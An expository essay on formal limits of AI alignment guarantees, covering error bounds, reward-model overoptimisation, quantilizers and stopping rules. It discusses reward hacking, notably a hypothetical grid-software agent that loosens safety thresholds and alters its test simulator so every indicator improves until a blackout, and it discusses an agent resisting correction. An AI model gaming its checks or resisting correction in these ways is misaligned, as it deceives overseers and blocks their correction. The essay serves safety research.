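The agent in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that never leaves its instrumental goal has a similar problem. An alignment test based on attributes would therefore have to show that the agent values nothing outside the list of things humans value, and developers can't check this by going through the list.

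## What guarantee would exclude catastrophic agents, and what would it cost?

An agent can agree with people about almost every state, or want more of everything they want, and still be badly wrong about the state it ends up pursuing. A limit on the error at every state would prevent this. The proof is short, but showing that a particular agent stays within the limit is much harder.

### Closeness at every state

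Suppose that f and g are bounded and differ by at most ε at every state, without exception. Then, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, expected human value in the limit is at least the maximum of f minus 2ε. The proof has three steps:

1. Since g is never more than ε above f, expected human value at power k is at least Eₖ[g] − ε.
2. By property 4 of optimisers, Eₖ[g] tends to the maximum of g.
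3. The agent values the best state for humans at no less than max f − ε, so the maximum of g is at least max f − ε.

Together, these give a limit of at least max f − 2ε, so the agent is not η-catastrophic for any η below that number.

At the original railway junction, where people value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, an ε of 0.1 guarantees a human value of at least 0.7 in the limit. No better guarantee is possible, because an agent could value the two best settings at 0.8 each and choose the wrong one. Any ε below 0.45 excludes a collision, because an agent that valued a collision as highly as the best setting would have to be wrong about one of them by at least 0.45.

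The guarantee also covers the period before the limit. Property 2 keeps the expected value of g at or above its starting level, so expected human value never falls more than 2ε below the baseline.

The proof requires only that the agent doesn't overvalue any state by more than ε (step 1) and doesn't undervalue the best state for humans (step 3). The agent could undervalue every other state by any amount without weakening the result. Developers would still have to rule out overvaluation by more than ε in every state, and the spike that defeats tests of agreement is an overvaluation.

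Winter Cross accepts that a limit on the largest error excludes the most severe catastrophes as ε shrinks, but argues that such a limit seems infeasible to guarantee. The largest error depends on the whole function, so a change in one tiny region can alter it drastically. An agent whose largest error is 0.01 and one whose largest error is 1 might give the same answer to every question anyone thinks of asking.

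### Searching for a flaw

If a flaw occupies one millionth of the sampling distribution, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3 million. At one minute per state, a person would need 50,000 hours to judge them all, or 25 years of full-time work. For a flaw that occupies a share s of the distribution, reducing the chance of missing it to 5 per cent takes about 3/s samples.

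If all 3 million samples agree, developers can be fairly confident that any flaw is smaller than one millionth. They can't rule out a smaller flaw, and in a continuous world a catastrophic agent can have a flaw of any size, however small.

That result relies on functions that can change as steeply as necessary. If f and g can't change steeply, a serious error at one state must extend to the states around it, so a thin spike is impossible. A small enough β then excludes full catastrophe. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Cross and colleagues, shows how small β must be.

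Take their continuous world with n dimensions, in which f and g both have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose that neither function has a slope greater than L, so that two states at a distance d differ in value by at most L·d. A fully catastrophic agent gives a value of 1 to some state b that is worth 0 to humans. As we move away from b, g falls by at most L per unit of distance and f rises by at most L. At a distance d, the difference between them is therefore still at least 1 − 2L·d. It is greater than the tolerance α everywhere within a distance of

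r = (1 − α) / (2L).

If b is at least this far from the edge of the world and sampling is uniform, the probability of a recorded disagreement is at least the volume of a ball of radius r, which is Vₙ · rⁿ, where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A test with β at or below Vₙ · rⁿ rejects the agent.

Let L be 10, so value can go from worst to best over a tenth of the world's width, and let α be 0.1. Then r is 0.045. The last column of the table gives the number of random samples that must all agree before developers can be 95 per cent confident that the disagreement rate is below β.

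| Dimensions | Largest β that excludes full catastrophe | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 32 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 470 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 1 in a million | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 34 trillion |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 10²⁹ |

In ten dimensions, V₁₀ is 2.55 and 0.045¹⁰ is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so β has to be about 10⁻¹³. Each person on Earth would have to judge more than 4,000 states. Ten dimensions is very few for describing a world, since the positions of four atoms alone take 12 numbers.

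No proof could give a larger β under the same assumptions, because the recorded disagreement can fill exactly this ball. This happens if f rises from b and g falls, both at the maximum slope, and the two roughly agree from the point where they meet. Choosing the test states deliberately doesn't help much either, because putting one within 0.045 of every point in the world takes more than 11 trillion states in ten dimensions.

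Catastrophe is even harder to exclude if the worst state is in a corner, where every coordinate has an extreme value, because only 1/1,024 of the ball then lies inside the world. To exclude partial catastrophes with η at 0.5, β would have to be about 3,300 times smaller than for full catastrophe, because an agent that is wrong by only 0.5 at its favourite state can have a narrower spike.

The result depends heavily on the slope, L. If L were 1 instead of 10, and the worst state were near the centre of the world, β could be 0.09 per cent in ten dimensions, and about 3,400 samples would be enough. Developers might be able to build an agent whose values change gradually from one state to another, but they can't choose how abruptly human values change, and at the junction a single switch can make the difference between a slight delay and a collision.

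Stronger assumptions about the form of the values can greatly reduce the number of states that need testing. Suppose that f and g are both weighted sums of ten known attributes, plus a constant. Then the values of g at eleven well-chosen states determine g, so if f and g agree about those states, they agree about all of them.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for efficient tests of this kind, which they compare to a driving test. They prove that, under sufficient conditions, a constant number of queries can verify exact or approximate alignment across an infinite set of test environments. Marklund and colleagues describe the approximate standard as uniform, meaning that the value an agent achieves must be within ε of the best possible value throughout. A uniform guarantee can therefore be verified efficiently, but the theorem shows this only for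 agents and environments that meet its conditions.

Developers who want to use such a test have to justify these conditions instead of taking trillions of samples. The conditions are difficult to justify for neural networks, which learn for themselves what features of a situation matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that theoretical work on optimising learned rewards typically assumes that rewards are linear in fixed, known features.

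### When the average error is low

In practice, developers usually have a learned reward function and a measure of its average error on data like those used in training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out that low training error does not guarantee low regret. They measure performance by normalised regret, where 0 is the best achievable result and 1 the worst.

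A small example that is not from their paper shows when a low error is enough. Suppose an agent chooses from a finite list of options whose true values range from 0 to 1, so regret and normalised regret are the same. Let q be the probability of the rarest option in the training data, and δ the average absolute error of the learned reward on those data. The agent chooses b, the option with the highest learned reward, but a has the highest true value.

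Since the learned reward of b is at least as high as that of a, the errors for a and b must add up to at least the difference between their true values, which is the regret. Each error contributes at least q times its size to the average. So q times the regret is at most δ, which gives

regret ≤ δ/q.

For a given set of options and training distribution, a low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. If the rarest option has a probability of one in a million, an average error of one in ten million limits the regret to 0.1. But for any fixed average error δ above zero, some training distribution allows the maximum regret. If the worst option is rare enough in training, the learned reward can overrate it so much that the agent chooses it, while the average error stays at or below δ.

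The bound is of little use to language model developers. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, so the rarest sequence has a probability of at most 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is far smaller than any realistic average error.

Training also changes which options matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* argues that a learned reward should be judged by the value of the policy it produces, and not just by its error on the original data, because the new policy determines what the system encounters.

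*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to retrain the reward model as the language model changes. A reward model learns from responses written by an early version of the language model, but then guides later versions that write differently. The paper shows that its estimates are inconsistent for the later versions, so more data from the early version won't necessarily correct them. The retraining gives more weight to the examples that the current version is more likely to write. Retraining after every few updates improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

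This method makes better use of the available judgements by reweighting them. If the early version writes a response once in a million times and the current version writes it almost always, one example has to count about a million times. But if the data contain no examples of a kind of response, no weighting can show how people would judge it.

Regularisation, which penalises an agent for moving away from its starting behaviour, makes rare options harder to reach. With the usual penalty, the optimal policy has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser, with a constant in place of the optimisation power. Suppose a worthless option starts with a probability of one in a million and has a learned reward of 1, while every other option has a learned reward of 0.9. The constant must reach about 138 before the worthless option becomes as likely as all the others combined.

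This protection depends on a limit on how much the learned reward can overrate an option. If the worthless option had a learned reward of 100, a constant of 0.14 would be enough, yet the average error would still be only about 0.0001. Regularisation therefore weakens the effect of a given error, but developers can't tell from a low average error how strong the penalty has to be.

Developers could also change what they train for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines agents that do well in training but pursue a different goal, a proxy, when circumstances change. Its theory assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy, not necessarily an optimal one. If the best action under the proxy differs from the best action under the intended goal in only one training situation in 10,000, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.0001 of the maximum average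 score, so it may count as nearly optimal.

The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret instead of maximising its average score. Good results elsewhere then can't offset a large loss in a rare situation. The paper proves that, under the shift it considers, any policy that is approximately optimal by this standard avoids the wrong goal, whereas maximising the average permits it. However, developers must include situations where the goal and the proxy favour different behaviour, and must have the correct reward for them. The method can't reveal an error in a situation that nobody has thought to include.

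### The information a safe objective must contain

A low average error might be misleading because people have supplied too little information about their preferences. Marklund and colleagues, whose work shows that a safe proxy must contain a lot of such information, give a lower bound in bits in their Theorem 1:

information ≥ D(v, u) / p, where D(v, u) = v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

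The bound has three terms:

- The safety threshold, v, is the expected value that the agent must achieve.
- The uninformed level, u, is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. It is roughly what an agent would achieve by optimising a goal unrelated to human preferences.
- The attainability, p, is the probability that an agent that knows how its environment works can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this is highest.

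D(v, u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability v to one that lands heads with probability u.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the uninformed level is 0.01, then D is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. The following table shows D divided by different attainabilities, both for this case and for an uninformed level of one in a million, where D is about 9 bits.

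| Attainability | Information if u = 0.01 | Information if u = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 kilobytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

In this range, the information depends far more on attainability than on the uninformed level. It increases 10,000-fold if outcomes are 10,000 times harder to attain, but only about fourfold if safe outcomes are 10,000 times rarer.

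Whether this much information is practical to collect depends on the row. A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, and usually less because choices partly repeat one another. Collecting 0.3 megabytes therefore requires at least 2.3 million choices, which a large company could gather. At one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.3 trillion. Information from other sources, such as books, also counts towards these amounts.

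### Why the information multiplies

The toy case of Marklund and colleagues, in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and, independently, one in a million is attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and then picking one group to be attainable. The agent brings about the outcome that its proxy ranks highest in that group.

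The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so for the agent to be safe half of the time, the groups' top-ranked outcomes must be safe with an average probability of 0.5. Without any information, that probability is 0.01. Raising it to 0.5 takes at least 2.3 bits per group, and because the rewards in one group give no information about those in another, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits for the million groups.

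Concentrating on some of the groups doesn't help. Making one top-ranked outcome certain to be safe takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Doing this for half of the groups and ignoring the rest would take an average of 3.3 bits per group, which is more than 2.3 bits.

Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan. Identifying one safe outcome is of little use if the agent can't bring it about, so the plan must name a second, a third and so on. If attainability is one in a million, the agent goes through an average of a million entries before it finds one it can attain.

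They apply this to a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test results, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A plan with millions or billions of outcomes would then take millions or billions of terabytes. This estimate is probably too high, because if many outcomes are safe, identifying one of them takes less information than describing it in full. If one possible record in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to identify a safe one, however long the record was.

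### Are the rewards really independent?

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and drawn from the same distribution, so what people say about one outcome doesn't help the agent judge another. Human preferences are related across outcomes, since an objection to one railway collision applies to others too.

The assumption also rules out knowing in advance that some kinds of outcome are much more likely to be acceptable than others. For example, people might be confident that the world would be tolerable if the agent switched itself off. If the agent could nearly always switch itself off, the designer would hardly need a contingency plan, but the agent would be useless.

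Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and extend the result in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all beyond it. The same bound holds, except that p is now the attainability of a cell, meaning the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in it.

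The bound would be much weaker if a large cell were much easier to attain than any single outcome in it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not be the case. Similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and in the extreme case, either all outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. If the environment is also deterministic, the cell is exactly as attainable as each of its members, and generalisation doesn't reduce the bound.

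The extension depends mostly on this step. The following figures, which are not in the paper, assume that each outcome in a cell is attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The threshold and uninformed level are again 0.5 and 0.01.

| Outcomes in a cell | Attainability of the cell | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
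| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 bits |

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the outcomes in a cell have in common. An agent that can build one city can almost certainly build another that differs by one brick. But the theorem groups outcomes by their value to people, and outcomes can be equally good for very different reasons. A peaceful world with many railways and one with none might be equally valuable, even if an agent could bring about only one of them. The more human values allow for such variety, the less information a safe objective needs.

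Theorem 2 therefore doesn't show that the requirement is too demanding to meet in the real world. It does show that the requirement would be too demanding if there were many independent facts about human preferences and we knew little in advance about which ones would matter.

The theorems also depend on when and how people convey their preferences. They cover only rewards for outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist, and not direct rewards for actions, such as training a system to imitate people. They also don't cover agents with limited power, for which even a proxy containing very little information can be useful.

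In these theorems, the designer must also supply the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the toy case, this is the only reason the designer has to plan for a million groups. If the agent could find out which group was attainable and then ask about it, the minimum would drop from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning about preferences after deployment, by asking about outcomes they are uncertain about and by receiving feedback on their actions. The agent would have to ask before it acted, and people would have to understand the outcomes it described well enough to judge them.

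## Can a limit on optimisation power keep human value high?

The guarantees discussed so far restrict what an agent values, but developers could instead restrict how strongly it optimises. At the railway junction where the initial probability of a collision is 1 per cent, a catastrophic agent with a power of 10 raises expected human value from 0.66 to 0.81, and it does damage only at higher power. If developers could keep the agent's power near the best level, the flaw in its values would matter much less.

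### Why a catastrophic agent can help at first

For the Boltzmann optimiser, a short calculation shows when extra power helps people. The optimiser's formula divides p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) by Z, the sum of that expression over all states.

1. As k grows, the logarithm of p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) rises at the rate g(x), and the logarithm of Z rises at the rate Eₖ[g].
2. The probability of x therefore changes at a rate equal to its current value times g(x) − Eₖ[g].
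3. Multiplying this by f(x) and adding up over all states gives the rate of change of expected human value, which is Eₖ[f·g] − Eₖ[f] · Eₖ[g].

The last expression is the covariance of f and g under the current distribution, so

d/dk Eₖ[f] = Covₖ(f, g).

Human value rises as long as the states that the agent values more than average tend to be those that people value more than average, and falls once this tendency reverses. At the junction, the correlation between f and g is positive if the initial probability of a collision is 1 per cent, so the agent helps at first. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the correlation is negative and the same agent does harm from the outset.

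A larger example has 1,000 ordinary states, with human values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the agent values each of them as people do. It also has one bad state, worth 0 to people and 1 to the agent. All 1,001 states are equally likely at the start.

| Optimisation power (k) | Probability of the bad state | Expected human value | Covariance of f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.067 |
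| 5 | 0.7% | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.78 | 0.006 |
| 13 | 4.1% | 0.79 | about 0 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.75 | −0.011 |
| 30 | 35% | 0.56 | −0.025 |
| 40 | 66% | 0.30 | −0.024 |
| 80 | 99.5% | 0.004 | −0.0005 |

At low power, the agent mostly moves probability from poor ordinary states to good ones, as people would want. By k = 13, nearly all the ordinary states that still have much probability have values close to 0.9. Moving probability among them gains little more, and the bad state's growing probability cancels that gain. At a power of about 34, human value falls back to its starting level, which is the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues, and beyond that the agent does harm. The agent's own expected value rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline in human value.

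### Which errors cause the reversal?

The agent's error is the difference g − f. In the example, the error is 1 at the worst state and 0 everywhere else, so it depends on human value. An error independent of human value would behave very differently.

The Boltzmann optimiser weights each state by e^(k·g), which is e^(k·f) times e^(k·error). If the error is independent of f under the starting distribution, e^(k·error) has the same average at every level of human value, so it cancels when the optimiser rescales the probabilities. Expected human value is then the same as if the agent had human values, however large the errors are. The cancellation fails only if the average of e^(k·error) is infinite.

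That average is infinite when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors don't become rare fast enough. An error of ten standard deviations almost never happens with a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. With a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it less common only by a fixed factor, so enormous errors do occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how much this matters when someone keeps only the top-scoring fraction of a set of candidates. The score, or measure, equals the goal plus an independent error, and they examine how the goal's value among the kept candidates changes as the fraction shrinks.

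| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure falls very slowly towards 0 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It rises and then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | It rises, then drops sharply to its starting average |

The drop in the last row occurs because the error follows a power law. A candidate with a poor goal needs a large error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, an error large enough to do this is likely to be much larger than necessary. The highest scores therefore tend to go to worse candidates. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal has the heavier tail, the measure correlates almost perfectly with the goal among the top candidates.

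Even in the worst of these cases, over-selection erases the earlier gains but isn't catastrophic. If the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection can't push the goal's average value below where it started.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this protection disappears when the size of extreme errors depends on the goal. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The 1,001-state example is a bounded version of this, because its only large error is at the bottom of the human scale.

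They also suggest a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping roughly the top half. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. In some of their own cases, stronger selection becomes counterproductive much later than the rule suggests. In the 1,001-state example, the correlation starts at 0.993 and the rule gives 12 per cent, but keeping about 4.5 per cent is best for people.

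A high initial correlation between a measure and human value is therefore weak evidence of safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown before. The measure used to choose a recommendation algorithm underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scores highest on the measure achieves a satisfaction of 986, when 56,539 was possible. They concede that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

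### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Regularisation for language models usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. The figures below give this divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that whether a penalty on divergence from the starting policy protects people depends on the errors in the learned reward. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, other policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

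For example, suppose the starting policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it gets a reward above one million with probability 1/100,000. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, but the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's probability were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

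In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy almost always acts as the old one did. If human value is light-tailed, its average therefore stays about the same, and all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is much milder than the catastrophes in the 1,001-state example because people end up no worse off than before training.

They prove that weakening the penalty raises human value without limit if human value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of human value. This agrees with the cancellation under the Boltzmann optimiser, which is the best policy under a KL penalty.

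A fixed cap on the divergence could work worse than a penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe an AI that can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average reward is very high, the AI gains a lot of reward by making the exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by lowering quality instead of exploiting errors less often. Kwa and colleagues think the cap would then probably leave human value near its starting level, but they do not prove this.

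They note that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping rewards to bound them has a drawback when the true stakes are large, since a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Bounding the reward also doesn't address the problem Cross and colleagues pose, because the catastrophic value functions in their theorems are already bounded.

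### What measurements of reward models show

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the best-known measurements of the reversal, using GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI language models. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, performance by the true standard began to fall when the divergence grew too large. Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall in best-of-N experiments.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails could be the cause by examining two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to a normal distribution. The rewards that the larger model gave to 30,000 random strings of text were harder to classify, but were consistent with a light tail.

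Sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so the experiments also included a direct search for strings with high rewards. The best string found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could write only responses from the top one in 600,000 by reward, which would raise the average far more.

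Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that responses with large errors also have features that people dislike. They mention other possibilities, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models or in strings that their search missed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

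If dependence is the cause, an error that is largest where human value is low can do damage without being extreme. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of human value but affects only responses of middling quality. Selecting for the highest scores then picks the middling responses whose scores the error raises most, so human value stops improving.

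### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), limits optimisation more directly. It starts from a base distribution over its options, such as the probability that a person in its place would choose each one. It ranks the options by its own values, keeps the top-ranked ones whose base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability.

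No option's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q.

The bound holds whatever the agent values, so it covers agents with fully catastrophic value functions. In the 1,001-state example, the bad state has a base probability of about 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent quantilizer chooses it at most about 1 per cent of the time.

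| Fraction kept (q) | Probability of the bad state | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The 10 per cent quantilizer does better than the Boltzmann optimiser, which peaks at only 0.79, where it chooses the bad state four times as often as the quantilizer does. The Boltzmann optimiser always favours the bad state over the best ordinary one, whereas the quantilizer is equally likely to choose any of the options it keeps.

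A quantilizer also gives much stronger protection against rare disasters than a cap on KL divergence. A 10 per cent quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats from its base distribution. If a disaster has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer causes it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. A policy limited only by a KL cap of 2.3 nats could cause it about 20 per cent of the time, because the cap limits the average change and an agent can concentrate that change on a single disaster.

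Combining a quantilizer with an alignment test gives a guarantee that neither provides alone. The following bound is not in the paper by Cross and colleagues. Suppose f and g lie between 0 and 1 and differ by more than α with probability at most β under the base distribution.

1. The quantilizer ends up in the region of large disagreement with a probability of at most β/q, so the expected difference between f and g under its choices is at most α + β/q.
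2. The same is true of a quantilizer with human values and the same q.
3. No distribution that obeys the 1/q limit has a higher expected g than the agent's own quantilizer.

The agent's quantilizer therefore falls short of the quantilizer with human values by at most 2α + 2β/q. If α is 0.01, β is 0.1 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the shortfall is at most 0.04. If all of about 3,000 samples agreed, we could be 95 per cent confident that β is no higher than 0.1 per cent, even if the world has hundreds of dimensions. Sampling can miss the thin spike that a maximiser would find, but the spike does little harm to a quantilizer, which can't concentrate on such an improbable region.

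All of this holds only if the developers test the agent on the same base distribution that it will choose from, and if disasters are rare in that distribution. At the junction where all four settings are equally likely, a 25 per cent quantilizer with the railway agent's values always causes a collision.

The limit also applies to good outcomes. If only one plan in a billion in the base distribution would cure a disease, a 10 per cent quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in 100 million attempts. To find one half the time, developers would need a q of at most two in a billion, and the cost bound would then place no limit on the probability of any disaster more common than that in the base distribution. Quantilizers suit tasks where good options are much more common than dangerous ones that the agent would rank highly. They are of little use for tasks that people have no idea how to do,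 for which a very capable agent would be most valuable.

Repeated choices weaken the protection further. The 10 per cent quantilizer in the example has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the bad state on each choice, so over 100 independent choices it has a 63 per cent chance of reaching that state at least once. The risk per choice is therefore significant if the bad state is irreversible.

The risk can be even greater when harm builds up over several steps. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, each of which has a 10 per cent probability under the base distribution and sits at the top of the agent's ranking. The base distribution produces the whole sequence once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately, choosing from the top 10 per cent, takes all six with certainty. Quantilizing over whole sequences instead limits the probability of disaster to one in 100,000,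 but the same limit applies to a beneficial plan that needs six equally unusual steps.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about limited power, which they call Goldilocks' Law (Theorem 3). The contemporary value is the best that an agent can do without any information, and the theorem uses a penalty on the KL divergence from a random choice among the policies that reach it. They show that for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy with at most that much information about human preferences, and some optimisation power, for which expected human value exceeds the contemporary value.

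The theorem's one condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others in the actual environment. If they were all bound to be equally good, shifting probability among them would achieve nothing.

The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as necessary. By the covariance identity, human value then initially rises at a positive rate, equal to η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies.

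The theorem applies to one conveniently constructed proxy, not to whichever proxy developers happen to have. An agent with values opposite to human values would make things worse at any level of power. The theorem also doesn't specify the right amount of power or the size of the benefit. If η is 0.01 and the variance is 0.04, human value initially rises by only 0.0004 per unit of power. The result is an average over possible environments and preferences, so human value could still fall in some of them.

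Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes". Theorem 3 supports this only in the sense that some improvement on the contemporary value is possible. The claim that too much power is catastrophic relies on a separate theorem about the information a safe proxy must contain, and on that theorem's assumptions.

### Stopping before the peak

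If human value rises and then falls, developers could stop optimising near the top. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) study early stopping in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning*. For the Boltzmann optimiser, the covariance identity leads to a simple rule, which the following derivation adds to the published results. Since f equals g minus the error, Cov(f, g) equals the variance of g minus the covariance of g and the error. The second term can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so

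d/dk Eₖ[f] ≥ SD(g) · (SD(g) − SD(error)).

Human value is certain to keep rising with optimisation power as long as the agent's value varies more than the error does under the current distribution. In the 1,001-state example, a developer who stopped when this condition no longer held would stop at a power of about 8, where human value is 0.76. This stopping point is cautious, but human value there is only 0.03 below its peak.

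But the rule requires knowing the size of the error under the *current* distribution, and optimisation changes that size. In the example, the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.03 at the start to 0.12 at a power of 8. A developer who measured it once before deployment and assumed it stayed at 0.03 would not stop until the power reached about 55, when human value is 0.07.

The developer also cannot learn the right stopping point from a similar case. If the bad state started with a probability of one in a million, human value would peak at 0.87, at a power of about 46. Stopping at 46 when the probability is really one in 1,001 gives a human value of 0.17. The two cases look nearly the same at low power because the bad state hardly ever occurs in either.

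Developers could also do as Neth suggests and stop when things get worse, which works if they can measure human value independently of the agent. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and gets rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. Every indicator improves until there is a blackout. Developers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many to list in advance.

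Even a well-chosen limit may not last. When the quantilizer in the example keeps 1 per cent of its options instead of 10 per cent, its expected value by its own standard rises from 0.86 to 0.91, but human value falls from 0.85 to 0.81. A company that judges its system by the system's own standard, and whose competitors have already raised their limits, has a reason to raise its limit too.

### Correcting the agent after deployment

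A limit on power could also be temporary, giving people time to correct the agent's values. The agent could learn what people want by asking questions and receiving feedback. Marklund and colleagues point out that it could also learn from the environment, which people have partly arranged to suit themselves.

In the 1,001-state example, one correction is enough to make the agent's values match people's. If people see the bad state and get the agent to lower its value for that state from 1 to 0, more power does only good. A 10 per cent quantilizer would take about 100 choices on average to reach the bad state, so people would learn of the flaw after one bad outcome, provided that they could undo it.

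Reviewing proposals before the agent acts avoids that drawback. High power then helps, because at a power of 80 the agent's first proposal is the bad state 99.5 per cent of the time, and the reviewer can reject it. Reviewing proposals only when the agent is uncertain would not be enough, because this agent confidently gives the bad state the highest value. A reviewer might also miss what was wrong with a proposal to modify the grid simulator.

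Feedback has a further weakness if the agent influences the people who give it. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the user tells the recommender at every step whether to go higher or lower. But earlier recommendations have already shifted the tastes behind those answers, and continual feedback doesn't prevent the poor result. Tests on a fixed dataset would miss this problem because users' tastes don't change during the test.

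Cross and colleagues also worry that a utility maximiser could try to resist correction, since an agent with different values would no longer pursue its present goals. They suggest that quantilizers could be easier to redirect when people discover a flaw. The cost bound gives this some support, because if resisting correction is rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom do it, even if it ranks resistance above everything else. But the bound applies to a single choice, so an agent with thousands of chances to resist needs either a very safe base distribution or people who correct it early.

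## How likely is training to produce a catastrophic agent?

How much developers need limits on power or later corrections depends on how often training yields a catastrophic agent in the first place. The existence theorems don't answer this question, as Cross and colleagues point out about their own results. A probability requires a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. With such a distribution,

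P(catastrophe) = (total weight of catastrophic proxies) / (total weight of all proxies).

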